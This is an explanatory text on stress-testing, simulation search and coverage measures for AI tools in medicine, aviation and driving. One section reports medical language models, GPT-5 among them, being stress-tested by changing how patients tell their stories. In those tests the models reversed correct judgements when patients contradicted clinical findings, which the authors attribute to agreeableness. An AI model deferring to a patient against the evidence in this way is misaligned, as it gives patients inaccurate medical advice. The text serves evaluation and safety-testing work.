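The expected relation between a reading and the score has to be medically correct, and some readings have no simple relation to it. Sepsis can cause either a fever or an abnormally low temperature, so a good model would fail a test requiring that a higher temperature never lower the score. Testers should also avoid creating impossible patients. If they raise the heart rate to 180 but leave the pulse at 70, they learn little from an odd score. These tests can't replace tests against correct answers, because an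 alert that never goes off would pass all of them.

Checklist testing is a systematic way to write such tests. Testers list what the tool has to handle. For each item, they write cases with obvious answers, changes that shouldn't affect the output, and changes that should move it in a known direction. Researchers developed the method for language software, which can change its answer because of a typo or an irrelevant word change, as D'Amour and colleagues note, citing a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues. Part of a checklist for the invented sepsis alert might look like this.

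| What the alert must handle | Obvious case | Change that shouldn't matter | Change with a known direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood results | Infection, very high lactate and falling blood pressure: alert | Lactate reported in different units | Higher lactate: score doesn't fall |
| Vital signs | Normal readings during a planned overnight stay: no alert | Temperature in Fahrenheit, not Celsius | Faster breathing: score doesn't fall |
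| Patient details | Healthy young adult with a broken wrist: no alert | Different name | New drug that weakens the immune system: score doesn't fall |

Many failures in the third column would be ordinary software faults, which could affect thousands of patients but take little effort to find this way. People write checklists from problems they can already imagine, so a checklist can miss others. Automated search can find some of those. Judging whether a set of tests is large enough is a separate problem.

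### Correcting a model that fails

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested and then repaired a model that predicts whether a man treated for prostate cancer will be alive ten years later. They used records of 85,432 American patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005. They asked five clinicians which features should always lower the chance of survival, all else being equal, and settled on nine, including age, the stage of the tumour and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer.

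One stress test of a cancer survival model assigned every patient in the test set the earliest tumour stage, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this for each later stage. The test didn't require knowing which patients had survived. Average predicted survival should never rise as the stage gets later, but for this model it moved up and down. Tests that varied PSA or one measure of how abnormal the cancer cells looked gave similar results. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the errors, because the model was trained on 68,345 patients and some of the errors occurred at values that many patients had.

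Vallon and colleagues then retrained the model with a constraint that prevented predicted survival from rising when any of the nine features increased. The odd patterns disappeared, and the AUC stayed at 0.77. With smaller training sets, the constraint improved performance at 100 or 200 patients and made little difference above that. The choice of constraint mattered, because constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge made the model worse.

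This is good evidence that developers can sometimes remove unwanted behaviour without reducing accuracy, but weaker evidence that the repaired model would be better for patients. The constraint forces the model to pass the check, so passing is not independent evidence of quality. The check also relies on averages. An unconstrained model could raise predicted survival for some patients and lower it for others, and these errors would cancel out, so testers should also compare predictions for each patient.

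The researchers also showed six clinicians charts of how the constrained and unconstrained models reached their predictions for 216 patients. The more the two charts differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the constrained model. But only one clinician reviewed each patient's charts, and the models were trained on just 400 patients, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether clinicians would notice such problems in a finished product.

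### Stress tests of medical language models

Language models accept free text, and people can describe the same illness in many ways. Since 2025, researchers have used stress tests to find out how much a model's answers depend on the description. Most of these tests take exam questions or short written cases and remove information, change the wording or reorder the answer choices.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on medical questions that come with an image. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removing the images reduced GPT-5's accuracy only from 81% to 68%. Some questions may have been answerable from the text, so the researchers selected 175 that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 still got 38% of these right without the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. When the researchers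 replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20%. Some of its earlier success must therefore have come from the familiar set of options.

Tests with missing images also show why scoring needs care. Without the image, GPT-4o got 3.4% of the 175 questions right, mostly because it declined to answer. An ordinary accuracy score ranks it last among the models, although declining is the safest response when essential evidence is missing. The pass mark for a test with missing inputs should be based on how often the tool gives a confident answer without any basis for it.

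The effect of reordering the options was smaller and less certain. After the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right without images and 8 more right with them. Gu and colleagues suggest that the increase may be due to chance, but the decrease could be too. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) uses a more informative design, in which one version swaps only the wrong options and keeps the correct one in place. Comparing this with a full shuffle can show whether a model depends on the position of the right answer.

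When a tool that talks to patients is tested on multiple-choice questions, the presence of answer options is a bigger problem than their order, because patients don't supply any. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that hiding the options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and by 3.9% on another set, MedXpertQA.

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested models by changing how patients tell their stories. They wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six changes: irrelevant detail, everyday wording, emotional language, events out of order, different demographic details, and patients who contradict the medical findings, such as one who insists that he doesn't drink although blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. When patients contradicted the findings,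 GPT-5 reversed nine of its initially correct judgements (27%), while DeepSeek reversed 6%. A small Qwen model reversed 27%, and a version of it with extra medical training reversed 14 of 28 (50%). Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 reversed its judgements because its developers had trained it to be agreeable, but they did not test this explanation.

Flip rates need to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that gives every patient the same answer has a perfect flip rate. Shen and colleagues believe they found a case like this in a compressed Qwen model, which rarely changed its judgements but scored poorly on their index of how well it extracted information. The evidence is mixed. When asked to decide which problem was most urgent, the compressed model was right in 39 of 40 cases and stayed right in 38 of those under stress, so it was clearly still making judgements. The index also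 rewards short answers, so a low score may partly reflect longer answers.

Counting only answers that were correct at first can also mislead. Some of those answers were lucky, and a model with any randomness would get a few of them wrong if testers asked again. Testers should therefore repeat the unchanged question too, and compare its flip rate with that of the altered one. It is also useful to compare models with clinicians, who may respond to a patient's tone as well. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives models and clinicians the same cases with changes to gender, style and format.

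### A test of ChatGPT Health

The most widely discussed of these tests concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could tell people how urgently they needed care. They wrote 60 cases and prepared 16 versions of each, covering every combination of two races and two genders, with and without a remark playing down the symptoms, and with and without an obstacle to getting care. This gave them 960 answers and let them study each factor while holding the other three constant.

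The remarks had the clearest effect. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with a remark and 3.3% without one. Many of the shifted answers were still acceptable, since only 18 of the 480 answers to borderline cases fell outside the two levels doctors accepted. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment. For race, the results were compatible with anything from half to seven times the odds of advice that was not urgent enough.

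The headline result, that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, comes from 33 of 64 answers about two illnesses, each written up with and without test results. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five a dangerous complication of diabetes. In another 128 answers, about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service never underestimated the urgency. Across all six illnesses, it did so in 17% of answers. The asthma failure is still serious, but 52% isn't an estimate of how often the service fails in emergencies generally.

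A contrastive test can reveal patterns that an average over all the cases would hide, as one smaller finding shows. For a person with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, the service displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions without laboratory values and vital signs, and in none of the 16 with them. In another suicide case, adding these values made the message more common. Neither pattern has an obvious medical justification.

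### Whether the failure could happen in use

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question. Members of the public don't usually write like this. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to six other models in several formats (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). They could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

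| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, four emergency cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The last two rows use the same message and differ only in the form of the answer. In every free-text answer counted as an underestimate, the model had advised seeing a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so the scorers recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient was asked to check or report, and a test with a single message cannot follow that up.

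This doesn't show that the models are safe, because someone having a severe asthma attack should go to hospital immediately, and advice to seek care the same day could still cause a dangerous delay. Free text did better in a separate experiment with a differently written asthma case. Three models recommended emergency care in all trials when they could answer freely, but in no more than 24% when they had to choose a letter. Testing one format can't replace testing the other, so a developer should test the format that the product uses and let the tool ask its questions.

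Rewriting a case can also change its meaning by accident. A doctor who reviewed Fraile Navarro and colleagues' 60 rewrites judged that eight had altered the urgency or the content, and the researchers replaced them. Without that review, they would have counted some reasonable changes in advice as failures.

Artificial changes to data raise a similar difficulty. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as much on the natural photographs in ObjectNet. A developer who chose the copy that was best at pixelated images might gain very little in practice. For the sepsis alert, blood results are often missing because the patient looked well and nobody ordered the test, or because the patient had only just arrived. The developer would therefore learn more by copying the gaps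 in the hospital's own records than by deleting results at random.

Published stress tests also become less useful with time. Gu and colleagues point out that many medical test questions are available online, so models may have memorised them during training, and that developers design their models to do well on popular tests. To address this, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* retested models on altered versions of MedQA questions they had answered correctly, an approach that helps until the altered questions are published too.

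A developer's private stress tests also become less informative with reuse, like any test set. Suppose the sepsis alert fails when blood results arrive four hours late, and the developer retrains it on records with exactly that delay. The next test should include delays of two, six and ten hours, and records from days when the laboratory really was slow.

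## Searching for failures in simulation

Some failures happen only when events combine in a way that few people would think to test for, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the few seconds before a pilot reacts to a warning. Developers can search for these combinations safely in a simulator, a program that imitates the tool's surroundings.

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation. Testers draw the conditions at random, each as often as it would occur in use, and count the failures. If the probability of failure is p and they make n runs, the standard error of the measured rate is about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. For a relative error of 10%, np has to be 100, so testers need to see about 100 failures. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years on one computer at a second per run.

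Testers can save time by directing the simulation towards failures. The best way to do this depends on what they want to know. A developer looking for a fault to repair may be satisfied with any failure, and engineers call this search falsification. But on an open road some failure is nearly always possible, because an oncoming car can swerve across too late to be avoided, so it is often more useful to find the most likely failure. Finding it still doesn't give the failure rate, because thousands of less likely failures may together be more common.

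### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding the most likely failure. It needs a simulator that models both the system and its surroundings in short time steps. Testers list the disturbances and give each a probability based on data or expert judgement. A disturbance is anything that varies by chance, such as the wind, a pilot's turn or an error in a sensor reading. Testers also define failure, which for aircraft is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

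A search program then chooses the disturbances and receives a reward of log p(x | s) at each step, where x is the disturbance and s is the current state of the simulation. The program receives a large bonus if the run ends in failure. Otherwise, it loses more points the further the run was from a failure, so that near misses are penalized less than runs that never came close.

The logarithms steer the program toward likely failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose two sequences of disturbances both end in a collision. The first needs two events that each have a probability of 1 in 10, so their combined probability is 1 in 100 and the sequence scores −4.6 before the bonus. The second needs one event with a probability of 1 in 2 and another with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so their combined probability is 1 in 2,000 and the sequence has a lower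 score of −7.6.

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of the sequences it has tried. In each run, the program follows branches that have earned high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new branch, completes the run at random and updates the scores. Other versions of adaptive stress testing use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses the disturbances.

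### The search for aircraft collisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues received prototypes of ACAS X as finished programs whose internal state they could not see. They therefore searched over seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so they could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

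The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers began with positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the most troublesome manoeuvres.

In some encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. Another failure arose with three aircraft because ACAS X decides which aircraft will climb and which will descend by exchanging messages between pairs. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, got the same instruction and kept closing in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem.

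The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten highest-scoring sequences from each encounter. Only ACAS X failed in 28 sequences, which came from 10 encounters, and only TCAS failed in 39, which came from 22. The number of encounters is the better measure because sequences with the same starting point are not independent. ACAS X also did better in large random simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

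### Recent tests of a commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous errors, produced a collision in about 3% of 300 runs.

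The method with the lower percentage may have been more informative. It found a wider variety of failures than adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat a single pattern, and its failures were far more likely on average under the researchers' model of sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, but when search time is limited it can return much less likely ones.

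Warner and colleagues assumed random sensor errors as large as a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring the truck's real ones. They reasoned that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. But a smaller error that always places the other vehicle too far away could be more dangerous, because random errors partly cancel out from one moment to the next.

### Estimating the failure rate

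Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from a simulation that produces failures too often. Testers draw conditions from a distribution q, in which dangerous conditions are common, and give each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's conditions in use, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. If a run's conditions are 500 times as common in the test as in use, a failure in that run counts as 1/500 of a failure.

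Suppose a hospital simulates how the invented sepsis alert's messages reach nurses. The messaging system is down 0.1% of the time, and 10% of the alerts sent during an outage get lost, so the true loss rate is 1 in 10,000. Measuring it to within 10% by random simulation would take about a million runs. Instead, the testers make 10,000 runs and simulate an outage in half of them. About 500 alerts get lost, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4%.

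Suppose that one alert in 10,000 is also lost while the messaging system is working, because of an unknown fault. The true rate is then about 2 in 10,000. There is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 runs without an outage will reveal this fault, in which case the testers would report about half the true rate, with a small calculated standard error. If one such loss does appear, its weight is about 2, as much as 1,000 of the other losses combined, and the estimate jumps to about 3 in 10,000. If the testers had simulated an outage in every run, they could never have found the second fault.

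*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that an estimate can collapse even when the new distribution produces more failures. Testers can look for a few very large weights, but this won't reveal the problem if the heavily weighted failure never appeared in the sample.

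Another way to estimate a small probability is to approach the failure in stages. In subset simulation, the first stage might be two cars coming within 20 metres of each other, and the next within 10. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, six stages are enough to reach a one-in-a-million event. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviews how industry tests automated driving. Practitioners consulted for the review already used similar techniques, but reported difficulty when a situation has many variables.

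### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known use of importance sampling for automated driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby simulated car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The other cars drove normally, as did this one most of the time. Most moments of driving carry no risk of a crash and only add noise to the training, so the researchers removed them from the training data.

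The table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
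| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues checked the first result by also running about 234 million ordinary simulated tests. After weighting, the accelerated crash rate agreed with the ordinary rate of 1.58 per 10 million tests. This is a good check, and few studies could run that many tests. But at that rate the ordinary tests would have contained only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a modest error in the accelerated estimate. The researchers also compared different types of crash, for which the numbers were even smaller.

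The track results are harder to check, because nobody can drive 20 million ordinary tests for comparison. Feng and colleagues also used simpler models of the surrounding drivers in the track tests to keep the experiment short, and expected to need around 10,000 laps with the fuller models. The speed-up of over 100,000 times therefore doesn't show what the method would achieve in more realistic traffic.

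In one version, the network learned only from crashes it had produced itself, which resulted in a poor sampling distribution. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. If the network stopped sampling a manoeuvre that could cause a crash, it received no further evidence about it.

Some of the same researchers have since used accelerated testing to evaluate Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that it would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. In the tests, the system also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

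Liu and colleagues describe the acceleration only as "orders of magnitude". A system this unsafe hardly needs it, because about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes. Checking the accelerated estimate against those miles would take little computing, but it would not show that the method works for a system that crashes once in a million miles.

### Whether the simulator matches reality

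Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that accelerated and ordinary simulation have the same expected result. If the simulated drivers behave unlike real ones, both results will be wrong. A safety case that relies on simulation therefore needs a separate claim that the simulator is accurate enough, with its own evidence.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes three kinds of bias in existing crash simulations: people may behave unrealistically, vehicles may move in ways that real ones can't, and situations may occur with the wrong frequency. Frequency matters less to a developer looking for any failure to fix, since a realistic failure deserves attention even if the simulator produces it too often. But accurate frequencies are essential for estimating a failure rate, and they must be at least roughly right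 to find the most likely failure.

In Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. However, the method described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses crash statistics to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so the similar crash rate mainly shows that this adjustment worked. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

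A stronger check would use crashes and near misses from a city whose data was not used to build the simulator. Developers can also repeat a real drive in simulation and compare the car's position and braking at each moment with those in the real drive. Neither check shows how people would react to a driverless car that behaves differently from a human driver, so developers also need to observe some of those reactions.

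Known differences between a simulator and reality can make failures look more or less common than they are. The ACAS X simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were probably more common than in real flight. It also gave the aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, which probably hid other failures.

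Sometimes a simulated failure doesn't happen on the real system. Testers may not have recreated the conditions closely enough, especially if the failure depends on a car braking within a particular tenth of a second. They should compare recordings of the two runs and find where they first differ. If the sensors gave different readings, for example, testers can feed the simulated readings directly into the real software. If the simulator turns out to be wrong, the developers have to correct it, repeat the search and review every claim that relied on the simulator, because the error that produced the false failure may also have hidden real ones.

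### When a search finds nothing

If 2,000 random runs produce no failure, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3 in 2,000 on the simulated failure rate. A search that selects disturbances instead of drawing them at random doesn't support such a limit, because it doesn't sample conditions at the frequency with which they occur. Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they note that they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

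The more reliably a search detects faults, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the hypothetical sepsis alert's software contains a serious fault. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9% if the search detects 90% of such faults, but only to about 44% if it detects 20% of them.

Developers can estimate what share of faults a search misses by planting some. Someone outside the search team makes copies of the software and puts a different fault in each, such as one that loses an alert when two blood results arrive in the same second. The team then searches every copy without knowing what the faults are, using the same settings and computing time as in the real search. Even if the team finds all 20 planted faults, the search could still miss up to about 14% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence.

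The ACAS X search passed an informal version of this test when it found the three-aircraft problem the developers already knew about. This shows that the search could find a real and rare fault, but one success is little evidence of how many others it would miss. Planted faults should also vary, because a search that keeps returning to one pattern, as in the truck tests, could find every fault of one type and none of another. People tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, so past incidents and earlier versions are a valuable source of more realistic ones.

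## Judging how much behaviour the tests have covered

A tool may pass all its tests because it works well, or because nobody tested it in the situations where it fails. To look for gaps, testers measure coverage, the share of relevant situations or behaviours that a set of tests has exercised. A coverage figure means little unless testers also state which situations or behaviours they counted as relevant.

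### What the figure is a fraction of

Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis alert lists 20 hazards and has tests for 19 of them. The tests cover 95% of the listed hazards. That figure leaves out any hazard that nobody listed, and a hazard with one test counts the same as a hazard with a thousand.

Counting operating conditions gives a different total to measure coverage against. Suppose the developer describes each admission by ten conditions, such as the ward, the patient's age group, the time of day and the wait for blood results, and divides each condition into five values, for a total of 50. Each patient has one value for every condition, so five patients can cover all 50 values. The developer could then report 100% coverage after five tests.

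Testers can also count combinations of conditions, regions of the input data or, for a neural network, patterns of internal activity. For any of these measures, someone has to divide a huge variety of inputs into a manageable number of parts.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other learned systems that act physically, recommends defining coverage by what matters for capability and risk, not by the number of test runs, and grouping generated cases by cause. For example, a thousand simulated nights on which a late blood result delays the alert would count as tests of a single problem.

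### Combinations of conditions

Many failures happen only when two or more conditions occur together. The invented alert might work when blood results are late or when a patient is on steroids, but fail when both are true. Ten conditions with five values each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, far more than the hospital's 50,000 admissions a year.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for any small group of conditions, rather than every combination across all of them. With ten conditions that have five values each, there are 45 ways to choose two conditions, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs. Each test covers 45 pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Some pairs have to be repeated, so the real number is a little higher, but a few dozen tests are enough.

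| What the tests must include | Number to cover | Fewest tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every value of each condition | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | A few dozen |
| Every set of three values | 15,000 | At least 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Pairwise coverage guarantees only that if a tool fails every time two particular values occur together, at least one test will trigger the failure. It is still a good way to find ordinary software faults, such as a program that crashes whenever a certain ward uses a certain unit of measurement.

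Passing one test of a pair of values is much weaker evidence about a learned model than about conventional software, because a learned model may fail in only some of the cases that share the pair. If a sepsis alert misses 20% of sepsis cases among patients on steroids with late results, a test on one such case has an 80% chance of not revealing the problem. Testers would need 14 such cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

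Pairwise tests can also miss failures that occur only when three conditions are combined. Each test includes 120 combinations of three values, so 40 tests include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 possible combinations, or 32%. The tests don't give a failure rate either, because they include rare and common pairs about equally often.

Some pairs can't occur, such as a newborn on a ward for the elderly. Testers have to remove these from the total, or coverage will never reach 100%. They should record the reason for each removal, because removing a pair that is merely rare or difficult also raises the coverage figure.

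### Regions of the input data

Nobody can describe every important difference between two photographs with ten conditions, so one alternative is to let a program find the differences. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called input domain coverage, which uses a second neural network to reduce each input to a short list of features. Testers count how many combinations of these features the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults.

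A related method can create new test inputs for the missing combinations. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that such inputs may not make sense. The features also come from existing data. If those data include no pregnant patients, the program has no basis for setting aside a region for them, and their absence won't appear as a gap.

Full coverage of regions can also require very little testing. Kim and colleagues applied a clustering method to the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and obtained 40 groups, which they could cover with 40 images, one from each group. They present this as evidence that a small, well-chosen set can reflect the variety of a large one. By this measure it can, but one image per group is too few to estimate how often the model makes mistakes within that group.

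### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one output. In 2017, *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold, t, for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons with output above t for at least one test / all neurons.

The idea of measuring how much the tests cover comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, so programmers look for such lines. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code and the differences in behaviour come from the learned numbers, so neuron coverage looked like a natural replacement.

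Neuron coverage varies greatly with the network and the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%, and reports that unusual behaviour could still be found after that. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activity gives a coverage of 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

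### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues carried out the best-known test of the idea. They altered sets of 100 images with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a network. They raised neuron coverage by adding a term that rewarded the attacks for making the network's activity more varied. They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car.

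They then checked whether sets with higher coverage fooled the network more often, looked more natural and produced a more even spread of predictions. They had 64 results for each property, covering different networks, attacks and thresholds. They judged natural appearance with two automatic measures and left out the four networks that read handwritten digits because the measures don't suit such images. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

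| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two strong results for fooling the network came from one network and one attack, at neighbouring thresholds. The study by Harel-Canada and colleagues is good evidence that developers shouldn't generate tests just to raise neuron coverage. It is weaker evidence that coverage itself makes tests worse, because the attack was set up to vary the network's activity as well as fool it. As the researchers gave more weight to varied activity, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. They say they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

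Other studies support this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier researchers probably found more faults with high-coverage tests because of the adversarial search that produced those tests. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title, where robustness means how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs.

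Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier study with nine models and four data sets. They divided generated tests into those that raised neuron coverage and those that didn't, and retrained the models on each group. The retrained models did not differ significantly in quality. Tests generated by directly attacking the network found more failures than tests generated to raise coverage.

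One of their results favours the coverage method, however. Retraining a model on the failures found by direct attacks did not repair those found by the coverage method, or the other way round, so the coverage method found some faults that the more productive method left in place. A developer looking for faults might reasonably use both, but should report the faults, not the coverage, as evidence.

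### Replies and newer measures

Researchers have looked for better measures of a network's internal activity than neuron coverage. One of these, surprise coverage, compares the network's activity on each test with its activity on the training data, and checks whether the tests cover the full range from familiar to unfamiliar cases. Two 2024 studies described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* found that surprise coverage tracked errors better than neuron coverage did. But in one of them, it was barely related to the number of object classes in the tests, while neuron coverage tracked that number quite well. A 2025 study in the same survey found that correlations between coverage and errors often changed with the data set and the number of tests.

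Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focus on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes neural coverage (NLC), which measures how the outputs of a whole layer of neurons vary together. NLC avoids an arbitrary threshold and was good at finding errors in the paper's experiments.

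Kim and colleagues object that NLC isn't a coverage measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, their variance, the measure of spread that NLC uses, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although nothing has become less tested. NLC's designers therefore ignore any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't tell what fraction of the network's behaviour they have covered or when to stop.

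A set of very difficult tests may find many faults but leave most ordinary cases untested. We therefore shouldn't reject neuron coverage, or any other coverage measure, only because it doesn't correlate with the number of failures found. But a coverage measure has to divide behaviour into parts that matter. Neuron coverage may not do this, because an output above 0.2 in one neuron may have no clear connection to any hazard, whereas a line of code usually has a purpose that a programmer can explain.

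A better way to compare measures is to plant faults in copies of a network and see which tests find them. In a small experiment, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty copies. Ordinary test images detected 44, and slightly altered images that the original network still classified the same way detected 46. The altered images were worth keeping even though they revealed no errors in the original.

For a tool like the invented sepsis alert, there is much less evidence about these measures. The survey counts 64 studies that used MNIST and 48 that used CIFAR-10, but very few that used tables of data such as hospital records. A developer could use low neuron coverage as a reason to look for missing cases, but high neuron coverage shouldn't support a claim in a safety case.

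### Estimating unseen kinds of failure

The Good-Turing rule uses the failures that testers have already seen to estimate how often a new kind will appear. Unlike a coverage figure, it doesn't require a list of everything that testers might cover.

Suppose testers run the invented sepsis alert on 10,000 randomly chosen admissions and sort its failures by cause. One kind might be a result recorded in the wrong unit, and another a patient with two records. Some kinds appear many times, but 12 appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next admission shows a kind not yet seen is

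12/10,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

This is because an admission picked at random from the 10,000 shows a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999 only if that kind is one of the 12 that appeared once. The chance of that is 12 in 10,000, and the next admission should have about the same chance of showing a kind of failure not seen before.

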